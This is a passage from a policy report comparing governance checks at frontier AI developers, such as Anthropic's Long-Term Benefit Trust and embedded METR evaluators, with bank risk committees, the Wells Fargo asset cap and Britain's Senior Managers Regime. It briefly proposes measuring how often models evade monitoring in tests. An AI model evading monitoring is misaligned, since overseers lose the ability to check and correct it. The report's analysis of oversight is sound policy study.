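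Conditional promises have some merit. A company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to fall behind, and competitors have a reason to take precautions if they believe the company will match them. But this works only if somebody can verify the precautions. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker without clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a list of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed its commitments because it learned something or because it backed down.

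### A trust that outlasted a stock-market listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This restraint is weak because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly gave up the same status in 2024. The change removed a legal purpose but did not remove anyone who could object to the company's decisions. Because xAI's reasons are unclear, the episode is poor evidence that competition destroys governance checks.

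Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to provide the missing accountability. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the trustees have no financial interest in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. They hold this power through a single share that pays them nothing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

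A public share sale is a likely time for a company to drop an arrangement that lets outsiders choose its directors, because new investors may object to it. Anthropic completed its sale on November 20, 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Despite competitive pressure, the trust kept its power to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and the share it holds has no expiry date.

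Investors could not easily have removed the trust, though. The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. Shareholders are one source of the pressure that the competition argument describes. The trust may have survived because the founders wanted it and had shielded themselves from shareholders, in which case its survival depends more on their continued support than on any weakness in competitive pressure.

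It is also hard to tell how much the trust restrains Anthropic. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, listed the seven board seats as of October 7, 2026. The trust had the right to fill four, but one of those was empty. That left three trust appointees and three other directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could restore its majority by filling the empty seat, but could not count on one until then.

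The agreement governing the trust is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company if enough founders leave, but sees it as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety.

Anthropic's warnings to investors are more pessimistic about acting alone. As Mowshowitz reads them, the company tells investors it will lose to rivals unless its AI helps build its own successors. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but it thinks slowing development works only if the whole industry does it. A company has legal reasons to list every danger it can foresee in a prospectus, so these warnings do not measure how much its checks hurt its business. They do show that Anthropic sees a conflict between moving slowly and staying competitive.

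Anthropic has already accepted one loss of business to keep limits on how its models are used. In February 2026, after the company rejected terms that would have let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War also labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, largely won at first, and then lost before a divided appeals panel in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

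The case counts against the idea that a frontier developer will drop any restriction that loses it business. However, the restriction limited how customers use a model, which is not a governance check, and the pressure came from a government instead of a rival.

### Embedded evaluators and the race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that competition can improve safety as well as harm it. In what he calls the "Race to the Top," a company adopts a good practice, shows that it is workable, and so puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

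In the two-lab example, a lab would keep its check if the researchers it would lose by dropping it were worth more than the 4 it would gain. Amodei does not claim that this always happens. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" and admits that his method works best for a company in the lead, although staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

The spread of safety frameworks gives him some support. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months of its own, and that some companies installed filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. But Stelling and colleagues studied frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul, so diplomatic pressure may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

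The copying also looks shallow. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of every peer would have scored 54 percent.

The gap was widest in risk governance, where a company that combined everyone's best practices would have scored 75 percent, while the median company scored 20 percent. More than half of the companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. If good governance spread readily between rivals, the typical company should have been much closer to the best. The scores cover only what companies put in writing, so some may have had checks they did not describe.

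A more recent test came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators. OpenAI promised to follow, as Amodei's account predicts, though no law required either company to do so.

Anthropic acted quickly on its promise. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees now have equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

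METR published its first results from this kind of access on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A governance check is supposed to let outside groups publicly question a company's judgment about its own models, as METR did here.

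Competition also limited what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected its evidence. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning behind those conclusions on trust.

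Critics doubt that such evaluators can stay independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects that evaluators who earn far less than the engineers they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's November disagreement suggests that its staff are still independent, but it doesn't resolve Gyges's objection. A company may also find it easier to accept evaluators who can only publish their findings than an officer who can stop a release.

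It is also unclear whether the race to the top explains why companies accepted outside evaluators. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company might therefore have accepted them to please the government or head off stricter rules. Altman's promise would count as real copying only if OpenAI's evaluators received comparable access and a comparable right to publish.

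### Learning from a handful of companies

There are too few frontier developers to separate these causes statistically, and all of them face competition, so they can't be compared with a similar developer that has no rivals. As competition intensified, models also became more capable, companies grew and American politics turned against regulation.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the labs' voluntary commitments. Oversight tended to be under more strain where the AI was more capable. This could be because capable AI is hard to oversee, or because the oversight arrangements happened to be badly designed. Rost concludes that six cases can suggest a pattern but cannot establish its cause.

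Companies also choose which reasons to publish. A developer that wants more revenue may prefer to say that pausing alone would make the world less safe. Anthropic has another reason to blame competition, because it wants governments to regulate the whole industry and a collective action problem is a good argument for regulation. Its explanation may be sincere, but it should not count as independent confirmation of the competition argument.

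Anthropic appears to have retreated furthest partly because it promised a lot and published its changes, while a developer that never promised to pause could not break such a promise. State attorneys general made some of OpenAI's checks conditions of its restructuring, so those checks are not evidence of how well voluntary restraint works. Checks can also fail without pressure from rivals, for example through a struggle for control like OpenAI's 2023 board crisis.

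Comparing commitments within the same company may be most useful, because they share the same leaders, investors and political environment. In 2026 Anthropic gave up a general promise that could have delayed its development by months. In the same year it added regular risk reports, gave its trust more say over outside reviewers and let evaluators into its offices, none of which has to delay a model for long. This fits the argument that competition leads companies to give up more burdensome restraints before less burdensome ones. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that fixed thresholds had become hard to apply and that public scrutiny was a more realistic substitute.

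A harder test would come if the trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer opposed a profitable release while a rival was about to launch a similar model. The trust has lasted so far, which shows that a voluntary check can survive in a competitive market. The record gives much less reason to expect a check to hold when keeping it would make a developer lose its place at the frontier.

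## Required risk committees in United States banks

Anthropic's leaders chose to set up its trust and use embedded evaluators. Since 2015, federal rules have required large American banks to have a board risk committee, and the biggest banks to have a chief risk officer as well. The banks' record helps show whether legally required checks restrain anyone.

The requirement grew out of the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to set up risk committees. (A bank holding company owns one or more banks, and "bank" here means either.) The Federal Reserve filled in the details in Regulation YY, which it finished in March 2014. It also required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions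 on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) points out that the Act did not explicitly contain this second requirement.

### What Regulation YY requires

As of July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* applies the full set of risk-committee duties to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The committee must work only on risk management, so a bank cannot assign this work to its audit committee. It must approve and periodically review the bank's risk-management policies, meet at least once a quarter, keep records of its decisions and report directly to the board.

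The committee's chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the bank in the past three years and is not a close relative of a recent executive. At least one member must have managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The rule does not require any member other than the chair to be independent.

The chief risk officer oversees company-wide risk limits and must report emerging risks and weaknesses to the committee. The officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and so can bring bad news to the committee even if the chief executive does not want to hear it. The bank must also set the officer's pay to be consistent with taking an objective view of the bank's risks.

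None of these provisions lets the committee or the officer veto a loan, a trade or an acquisition. The accompanying rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash on demand, leave the approval of new products to senior management. An AI law copied from this text would therefore ensure that a committee heard about the risks, but executives would still decide whether to release a model.

Congress raised the asset threshold for a required risk committee to $50 billion in 2018. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies* (2019) then raised the threshold for the fuller standards to $100 billion.

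| Bank's total assets | Original rule, from 2015 | Rule in force in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $50 billion | Risk committee, if publicly traded | Neither |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Risk committee and chief risk officer | Risk committee |
| $100 billion or more | Risk committee and chief risk officer | Risk committee and chief risk officer |

A growing bank must comply by the start of the fifth quarter after its average assets reach $100 billion, or the ninth quarter after they reach $50 billion.

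### Strong risk management and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored the strength of risk management in every year from 1994 to 2009 at 72 listed banks, which together held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

The score combines six facts about a bank. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board committee overseeing risk had an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than the average committee. The pay measures are meant to indicate how much power the officer had, since a bank may employ a risk officer whom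 the traders ignore.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk by how far a bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. The average fall was 4.7 percent. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had a fall about 5.4 percent smaller in the simplest comparison, which would reduce the average to 4.4 percent. The fall was 13.2 percent smaller when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, which would reduce the average to 4.1 percent. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

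Under a broad definition of the role, every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. The crisis happened anyway, so having one did not by itself protect the banks. Any protection came from the officer's standing and how active the risk committee was, which are harder to require by law.

It is also possible that strong risk management did not cause the lower risk, and that cautious banks were simply more likely to adopt it. Suppose ten cautious banks each lose 2 on a bad day and ten bold banks each lose 6. Eight of the cautious banks and two of the bold ones choose to have a strong committee, but the committees have no effect on losses. The ten banks with committees lose an average of (8 × 2 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 2.8, and the ten without lose an average of (2 × 2 + 8 × 6) / 10 = 5.2. A researcher would find much lower risk at the banks with committees, yet a law that forced committees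 on the other ten would leave the average loss across all twenty banks unchanged at 4.

Ellul and Yerramilli address this possibility by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent caution. But a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. They ran further statistical tests, which suggest that such changes cannot explain the whole result, but they accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Their study also ends before Regulation YY took effect, so it cannot show what happens when banks are required to appoint a risk officer.

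### What happened when the law forced committees on banks

Balasubramanyan and colleagues used Dodd-Frank as a natural experiment. Of the 52 banks in their 2019 paper that were above $10 billion both when the Act passed and when the rule took effect, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 did not. The law changed something only for the 14. The researchers compared the two groups with a method called difference-in-differences:

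effect of the requirement = (change in risk at the 14 forced banks) − (change in risk at the other 38).

Both groups went through the same recovery and were subject to the rest of Dodd-Frank, so subtracting one group's change in risk from the other's should remove those influences. Risk, measured by daily movements in a bank's share price, fell a great deal in both groups. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

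The researchers also compared four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer with 19 that already had one. Risk at the four banks was higher than it would have been if it had followed the trend at the others, by about 23 percent of the typical level. But four banks are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Earlier work by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, which they cite, did find that banks made more use of risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, perhaps because having one made the other executives feel safe.

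Banks just above the $10 billion line should be similar to banks just below it in everything except the legal duty. A comparison of the two groups also showed no significant effect.

A later version of the study extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 variations of the analysis. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), written by the same researchers, reports that the requirement was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent of the variations, significantly higher risk in 14 percent, and no significant change in the other 83 percent. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction even if the committees had no effect, so the 3 percent is not evidence of a benefit. The 14 percent is not strong evidence of harm either, because the variations reuse the same few banks.

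The study could miss a real benefit because risk rose more during the crisis at banks that already had committees than at those that did not. Their risk therefore had further to fall afterward, which makes the improvement at banks forced to add them look small by comparison. Leaving out the crisis years fixes part of this problem, and the committees still showed no effect on share price movements. The findings are stronger evidence against a large reduction in risk than against a small one.

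Another possibility is that the banks that gained most from a committee already had one. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (2021) that the share of banks above $10 billion with a committee rose from 20 percent in 2003 to more than half in 2009, before the Dodd-Frank Act passed. Among smaller banks, which the Act did not cover, the share reached 39 percent by 2018.

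Banks compete hard, yet many adopted a risk committee when no statute required one. This is some evidence against the claim that governance checks last only if the law imposes them on everyone. However, Stulz and colleagues suggest that supervisors may have pressed banks to adopt committees, so the choice may not always have been voluntary. A committee also costs a bank little, and under the competition argument inexpensive checks should survive anyway.

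### Why a committee may leave risk unchanged

Stulz and colleagues argue that there was no reason to expect risk committees to make banks safer. In their account, a risk committee makes sure that the board can trust the bank's risk figures, just as an audit committee makes sure that it can trust the accounts. A board with better risk figures may decide to take either less risk or more.

A risk committee can make a bank better informed and also riskier. Suppose a bank's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day, is $100 million. Without a committee, the board thinks the true figure could be anywhere from $75 million to $125 million. With one, the range narrows to between $90 million and $110 million. If the board will accept a true figure of up to $125 million, it can now let the estimate rise to about $115 million.

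A study of banks with more than $10 billion in assets from 2003 to 2018 found no fall in risk after a bank added a risk committee. Risk did not fall whether banks set up the committee before the end of 2010 or added it later, knowing that the law would require it. The result is therefore not limited to banks that were reluctant to add one.

They also interviewed 20 committee chairs in 2017, for more than two hours each on average. The chairs of the bank committees said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meetings. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs rated the frequency of disagreement with management over risk policy at 1.7. Several explained that managers settle disputes before the meeting, so a low score might mean that the committee has already influenced the policy. It might equally mean that the committee rarely objects, and a regulator could not tell which from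 the minutes alone.

A more basic problem is whom the directors serve. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) asked why some large banks did better than others between July 2007 and December 2008. According to Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, they studied 164 banks in 32 countries, whose shares lost 52 percent on average. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, judged by features such as independent directors and the make-up of committees, generally did worse.

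Shareholders had liked the risks while they were profitable. The quarter of banks that performed worst in the crisis had returned 39 percent in 2006 before losing 85 percent, while the quarter that performed best had returned 26 percent before losing 15 percent. Beltratti and Stulz think this fits a simple explanation, that the supposedly better boards pursued what shareholders wanted before the crisis. Their evidence, like Ellul and Yerramilli's, is a correlation and open to the same doubts.

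A director of an AI developer can be independent of the chief executive and still be loyal to investors. In the example of the two labs, an independent director who cared only about one lab's shareholders would vote to drop that lab's check. A governance requirement meant to protect outsiders has to give someone a duty to those outsiders or a reason to fear the regulator.

Some evidence is more favorable. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks, found significantly better performance at banks whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. Stulz and colleagues cite research by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, which found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive. Both findings concern board practices and reporting lines, so they are compatible with the view that a committee's existence makes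 little difference.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it failed in March 2023. The bank served technology start-ups, whose deposits grew rapidly in 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had strong reason to withdraw their money once they learned of the losses, and on March 9 they withdrew about $42 billion. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's report quoted by beSpacific.

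SVB had no working chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, while interest rates were climbing fast. Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023) reported that Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April and left in October, and that her successor, Kim Olson, started in December.

The rule did little to prevent Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) from going without a chief risk officer. SVB's average assets passed $100 billion around the middle of 2021, so under the rule's timetable it would have had to have a chief risk officer from about July 2022, when the post was already vacant in practice. Under the original $50 billion threshold, the requirement would have started well before then. The rule also sets no deadline for replacing a chief risk officer and doesn't require a deputy to step in. An AI law could easily include both requirements.

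But the vacancy probably did not cause the bank's failure, because SVB had bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021, when it had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer.

In its review of SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) listed the bank's failings first, finding that its directors and managers "failed to manage their risks." The board did not get adequate information from management and did not hold management to account. When SVB's models showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the assumptions. According to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*, the bank hired a consultant in April 2022 who reported that its deposits were safer than previously thought. The San Francisco Standard's *Fed Faults Itself, Silicon Valley Bank Executives for Collapse* (2023) notes that executives' pay depended on short-term profits and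 the share price, and that none of it was tied to managing risk.

The review criticized the Federal Reserve's own supervisors almost as harshly. They did not appreciate how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew, and when they did find problems, they failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. In May 2022 they formally criticized the board's oversight, the risk-management program and the internal audit department, which are the things a governance requirement is supposed to secure. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, and had continued to operate as usual despite them.

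The review blamed the 2019 loosening of the rules and a shift in supervisory policy that made examiners slower to act, though it acknowledged that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure." The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes the emphasis on deregulation and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases.

A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that bank supervision had come to resemble management consulting, and that examiners should focus on the core financial risks that brought SVB down. This criticism bears directly on governance rules, because the hours examiners spend on charters and reporting lines are not available for asking what happens to a bank's bonds if rates rise by three percentage points. The criticism is only partly fair, though, since the examiners correctly identified SVB's poor governance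 in May 2022 and had ten months to act on it before the bank failed.

The bank failed first, by taking the risk and then changing the measurements, and the supervisors failed to use the power they had. The rule had gaps, but the same supervisors would have had to enforce a better one.

### The Wells Fargo asset cap

The Federal Reserve backed its governance demands on Wells Fargo with a serious penalty. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized. The bank had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer through the later years of the scandal. But in 2017 an investigation by its independent directors found that the retail bank's main risk officer reported to the head of the retail bank, who set the sales targets.

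On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing its total assets beyond their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its board's oversight and its risk management. The bank could still lend and take deposits within that limit. It had to write plans for these improvements that the Federal Reserve found acceptable, carry them out, and have an outside party review the results.

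The cap lasted more than seven years. At the end of 2024 Wells Fargo still had about $1.93 trillion in assets, while JPMorgan Chase had grown from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion. Nobody knows how fast Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap, especially with its reputation so damaged. Growing at a modest 3 percent a year for seven years, it would have reached about $2.4 trillion. At a profit of 1 percent of assets, the additional $450 billion or so would have earned about $4.5 billion a year by the end. The bank also reported hiring about 10,000 more people for risk and control work and spending about $2.5 billion a year more on it than in 2018.

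The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after concluding that Wells Fargo had met the conditions. The cap had given the bank an unusually large financial incentive to improve its governance, but it is hard to say how much the governance improved. The Federal Reserve both designed the remedy and judged its success, and no one can observe how the bank would have changed without the cap. As late as September 2024, another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found weaknesses in the bank's controls against money laundering.

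Unlike a fine, a cap on a company's growth does not depend on the regulator detecting a committee that merely defers to management, because the cap stays in place until the company proves that its governance works. A regulator that is unsure can leave the cap in place, and the company bears the loss. This gives the regulator a great deal of power, so the company needs clear conditions for lifting the cap and a court that can review a refusal.

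An equivalent for an AI developer might freeze the computing power it uses for training, or stop it from releasing more capable models. Either would need several things that the Federal Reserve already had:

- **A quantity to freeze.** Banks report their assets every quarter under common accounting rules. A regulator would need similar reports of a developer's computing power, including chips it rents from others or uses abroad.
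- **Legal authority over the company.** The Federal Reserve supervises every bank holding company and can issue binding orders. An AI regulator would need a statute that gave it comparable power.
- **Conditions for ending the freeze,** with a reviewer competent to judge them.

Even then, a developer could partly get around a cap on computing power by improving its methods to get better models from the same computing power, just as Wells Fargo could earn more under its asset cap from fees, which need few assets. A ban on releases would be easier to check, but the developer could still build stronger models and use them internally. The ban would also have to exempt security fixes, or it would leave customers with unsafe software.

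Timing may be the biggest difference, because a bank can go seven years without growing and remain large and profitable, while a frontier developer that made no progress for one year might no longer be at the frontier. Even a short freeze would therefore be a powerful threat, but the regulator might hesitate to use it, and the developer would fight it much harder than Wells Fargo did.

### What an AI risk committee would measure

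A bank's chief risk officer brings the committee figures that everyone in the industry recognizes, including how much capital the bank has against losses, how much cash it could raise in a month, and how many borrowers have stopped paying. The board sets limits on many of these figures, and managers have to explain any breach. But the chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed complained that risk has no common rulebook like the one for accounting, and SVB's managers showed how much the figures depend on assumptions.

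Banks can check many of their risk estimates against results. If a bank estimates that its trading losses will exceed a certain amount on only 1 percent of days, that should happen two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. If it happens 15 times, the risk committee knows the estimate is wrong. But if an AI developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, a year without one provides almost no evidence about whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50.

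An AI risk committee would therefore have to rely on less direct measures. Some would describe the models, such as how much they help a novice with a dangerous biological task or how often they evade monitoring in tests. These come closest to measuring the danger itself, but Anthropic's difficulty with ambiguous biology tests suggests that directors would often get results that support two different decisions. Other measures would describe the company, such as how many safety problems remain open past their deadline, how often managers released a model over the risk officer's objection, and how long hired hackers needed to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

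Measures of the company, such as the number of unresolved findings or recorded objections, are easier to define, and a committee could start using them immediately. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 unresolved warnings were a better guide to its condition than its own models. These measures are also easier to manipulate, because managers can mark a finding as resolved without fixing the problem or persuade the risk officer not to record an objection. A committee would need both kinds of measure, and someone outside management to check how the staff produced them.

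At the largest banks, resident examiners do some of that checking. They work alongside the staff all year, can demand documents and can compare one bank's figures with another's. METR's evaluators at Anthropic have similar access but no legal power to demand anything, and what they learn about one developer is of limited use until they can examine others too. To make an AI risk committee effective, regulators would have to specify what developers report to it and send in examiners who can verify the reports and order changes when nobody acts on them.

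## Personal duties for named executives in British finance

When Wells Fargo's governance failed, the Federal Reserve restricted the bank. British regulators can also punish the person in charge. The Senior Managers Regime has required each top executive of a British bank to have a written area of responsibility since March 2016. A regulator can fine or ban an executive who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in that area. An equivalent for AI would make a named person at each frontier developer accountable for decisions such as whether to release a model.

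### Why Parliament wanted names

The regime was a response to the financial crisis and the LIBOR scandal of 2012, in which traders at several banks rigged a benchmark interest rate. Parliament appointed a commission on banking standards that July, and it reported in 2013. Two regulators now run the system it recommended. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

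The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's complaint that senior bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making." If a dozen people had approved a disastrous product together, each could blame the other eleven. The commission concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere." Requiring a risk committee does not solve this problem and might make it worse, because executives could then blame the committee too.

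### How the regime works

A bank first applies its own fitness test to a candidate, covering honesty, competence and financial soundness. It must also get references covering the past six years, so that someone with a bad record cannot quietly move between firms. It then applies to the PRA, the FCA or both for approval, and the candidate normally cannot start without it. The approval requirement covers the chief executive, other top managers and some outside directors, such as the chair of the risk committee.

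Regulators almost never formally refuse anyone. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, and by then it had never issued a formal rejection. Firms withdrew 98 applications, some perhaps because they expected a refusal. Even if the PRA would have refused all 98, that would be only about 7 percent of the applications it received.

The regime also limits how long a post can go without an approved holder. Silicon Valley Bank had no working chief risk officer for about eight months. A British firm could cover an unexpected absence without approval for only 12 weeks in a year. In 2025, the regulators proposed making this limit more flexible.

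Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. The firm also maps all the statements together to reveal gaps and overlaps. Regulators require firms to assign certain responsibilities, including the firm's culture, treatment of whistleblowers and use of outside suppliers. Supervisors use the statements in their everyday work. Sam Woods, the head of the PRA, said in 2018 that they would ask "which senior manager is on the hook."

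The duty of responsibility gives the statements legal force. To punish a manager under it, a regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the breach fell within the manager's area, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* describes the test as objective. The regulator compares the manager's conduct with what a reasonable manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done, so good intentions are not a defense.

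Senior managers must also follow personal conduct rules. Among other things, they must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control, and must tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. A manager can break these rules even if the firm has done nothing wrong.

Finally, a senior bank manager commits a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, by recklessly taking or agreeing to a decision that causes the bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the decision caused the failure, that the manager was aware it might, and that the manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. In Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law*, the lawyer Greg Brandman predicted that people would largely see the offense as political.

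The offense would suit AI developers poorly if a legislature copied it word for word. It applies only when the company fails, but an AI developer could cause a catastrophe for outsiders while remaining solvent.

### Who has to prove what

The 2013 Act originally put the burden of proof on senior managers, making them liable for any breach in their area unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. The government abandoned this presumption in October 2015, before the regime began. It had decided to extend the regime from banks to nearly all financial firms, and argued that the presumption would be disproportionate for the smaller ones.

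That reason does not explain why the largest banks also needed relief, since the government could have exempted only small firms. A stronger objection to the presumption is that it could end the career of a careful manager who kept poor records.

Suppose 100 banks break a rule. In 30 cases the evidence shows that the manager took reasonable steps, in 30 it shows that the manager did not, and in 40 there are too few records to tell. Under the original burden of proof 70 managers would be liable, compared with 30 under the present one. The original burden gives managers a strong reason to document their decisions, while the present one can reward a careless manager for writing little down.

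An AI law would cover only a handful of large companies, so the argument about small firms would hardly apply. Legislators could keep the burden of proof on the regulator and still require a written record of each major decision, with a separate penalty for failing to keep one. That would shrink the group of 40 without presuming anyone guilty.

### Investigations and fines

Regulators have investigated many senior managers and punished very few. The FCA (2020) said it opened 34 investigations involving at least one senior manager between March 2016 and September 2020. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* later reported 68 investigations since 2017, of which 35 had closed and two had led to final notices, the documents that impose a penalty. These counts come from separate information requests and may use different definitions of an investigation, so they do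 not form a single series.

In a later reply, the FCA said it had opened 12 investigations into senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 1 in 2024. Of the 30 closed cases for which it gave outcomes, 2 ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action, and it had banned no one in those cases.

In the best-known case, the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reported that this was still the only enforcement action under the regime seven years after it began.

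The first penalty under the rules specific to senior managers came in 2023. TSB, a retail bank, had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank about £48.5 million. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* reports that the PRA then fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not done enough to check his supplier's assurance that it was ready for the move, and the PRA could fine him for that without showing that moving the customers was a bad idea.

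The PRA later fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £119,000 over breaches of large-exposure limits and poor record-keeping. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* notes that the PRA did not fine the bank itself because the bank was closing and short of money. One advantage of personal duties over corporate liability is that executives may be able to pay a fine when their company cannot.

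Other cases concerned executives' candor with the FCA. Saunders's *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings* describes the FCA's decision to fine the chief executive of BancTrust for failing to disclose three matters to it. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley and a fine of about £1.1 million over a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Stephenson Harwood, in *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, sees a trend toward punishing senior managers who withhold information.

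The record is mostly about managers who did not check, broke clear limits or did not tell the truth. It contains little about managers who understood a risk but judged it badly, the case that matters most at an AI developer.

The fines are also small. If 2 in 30 investigations end in a penalty, and the penalty is the size of Abarca's, the expected fine for a manager under investigation is about £5,400. That would hardly deter an executive whose shares would gain millions from a successful release. A ban, years under investigation and public disgrace are much more frightening. An AI law could add to these deterrents by deferring part of executives' pay for several years and withholding it if they fall short of their duties. British banks already defer pay under separate rules.

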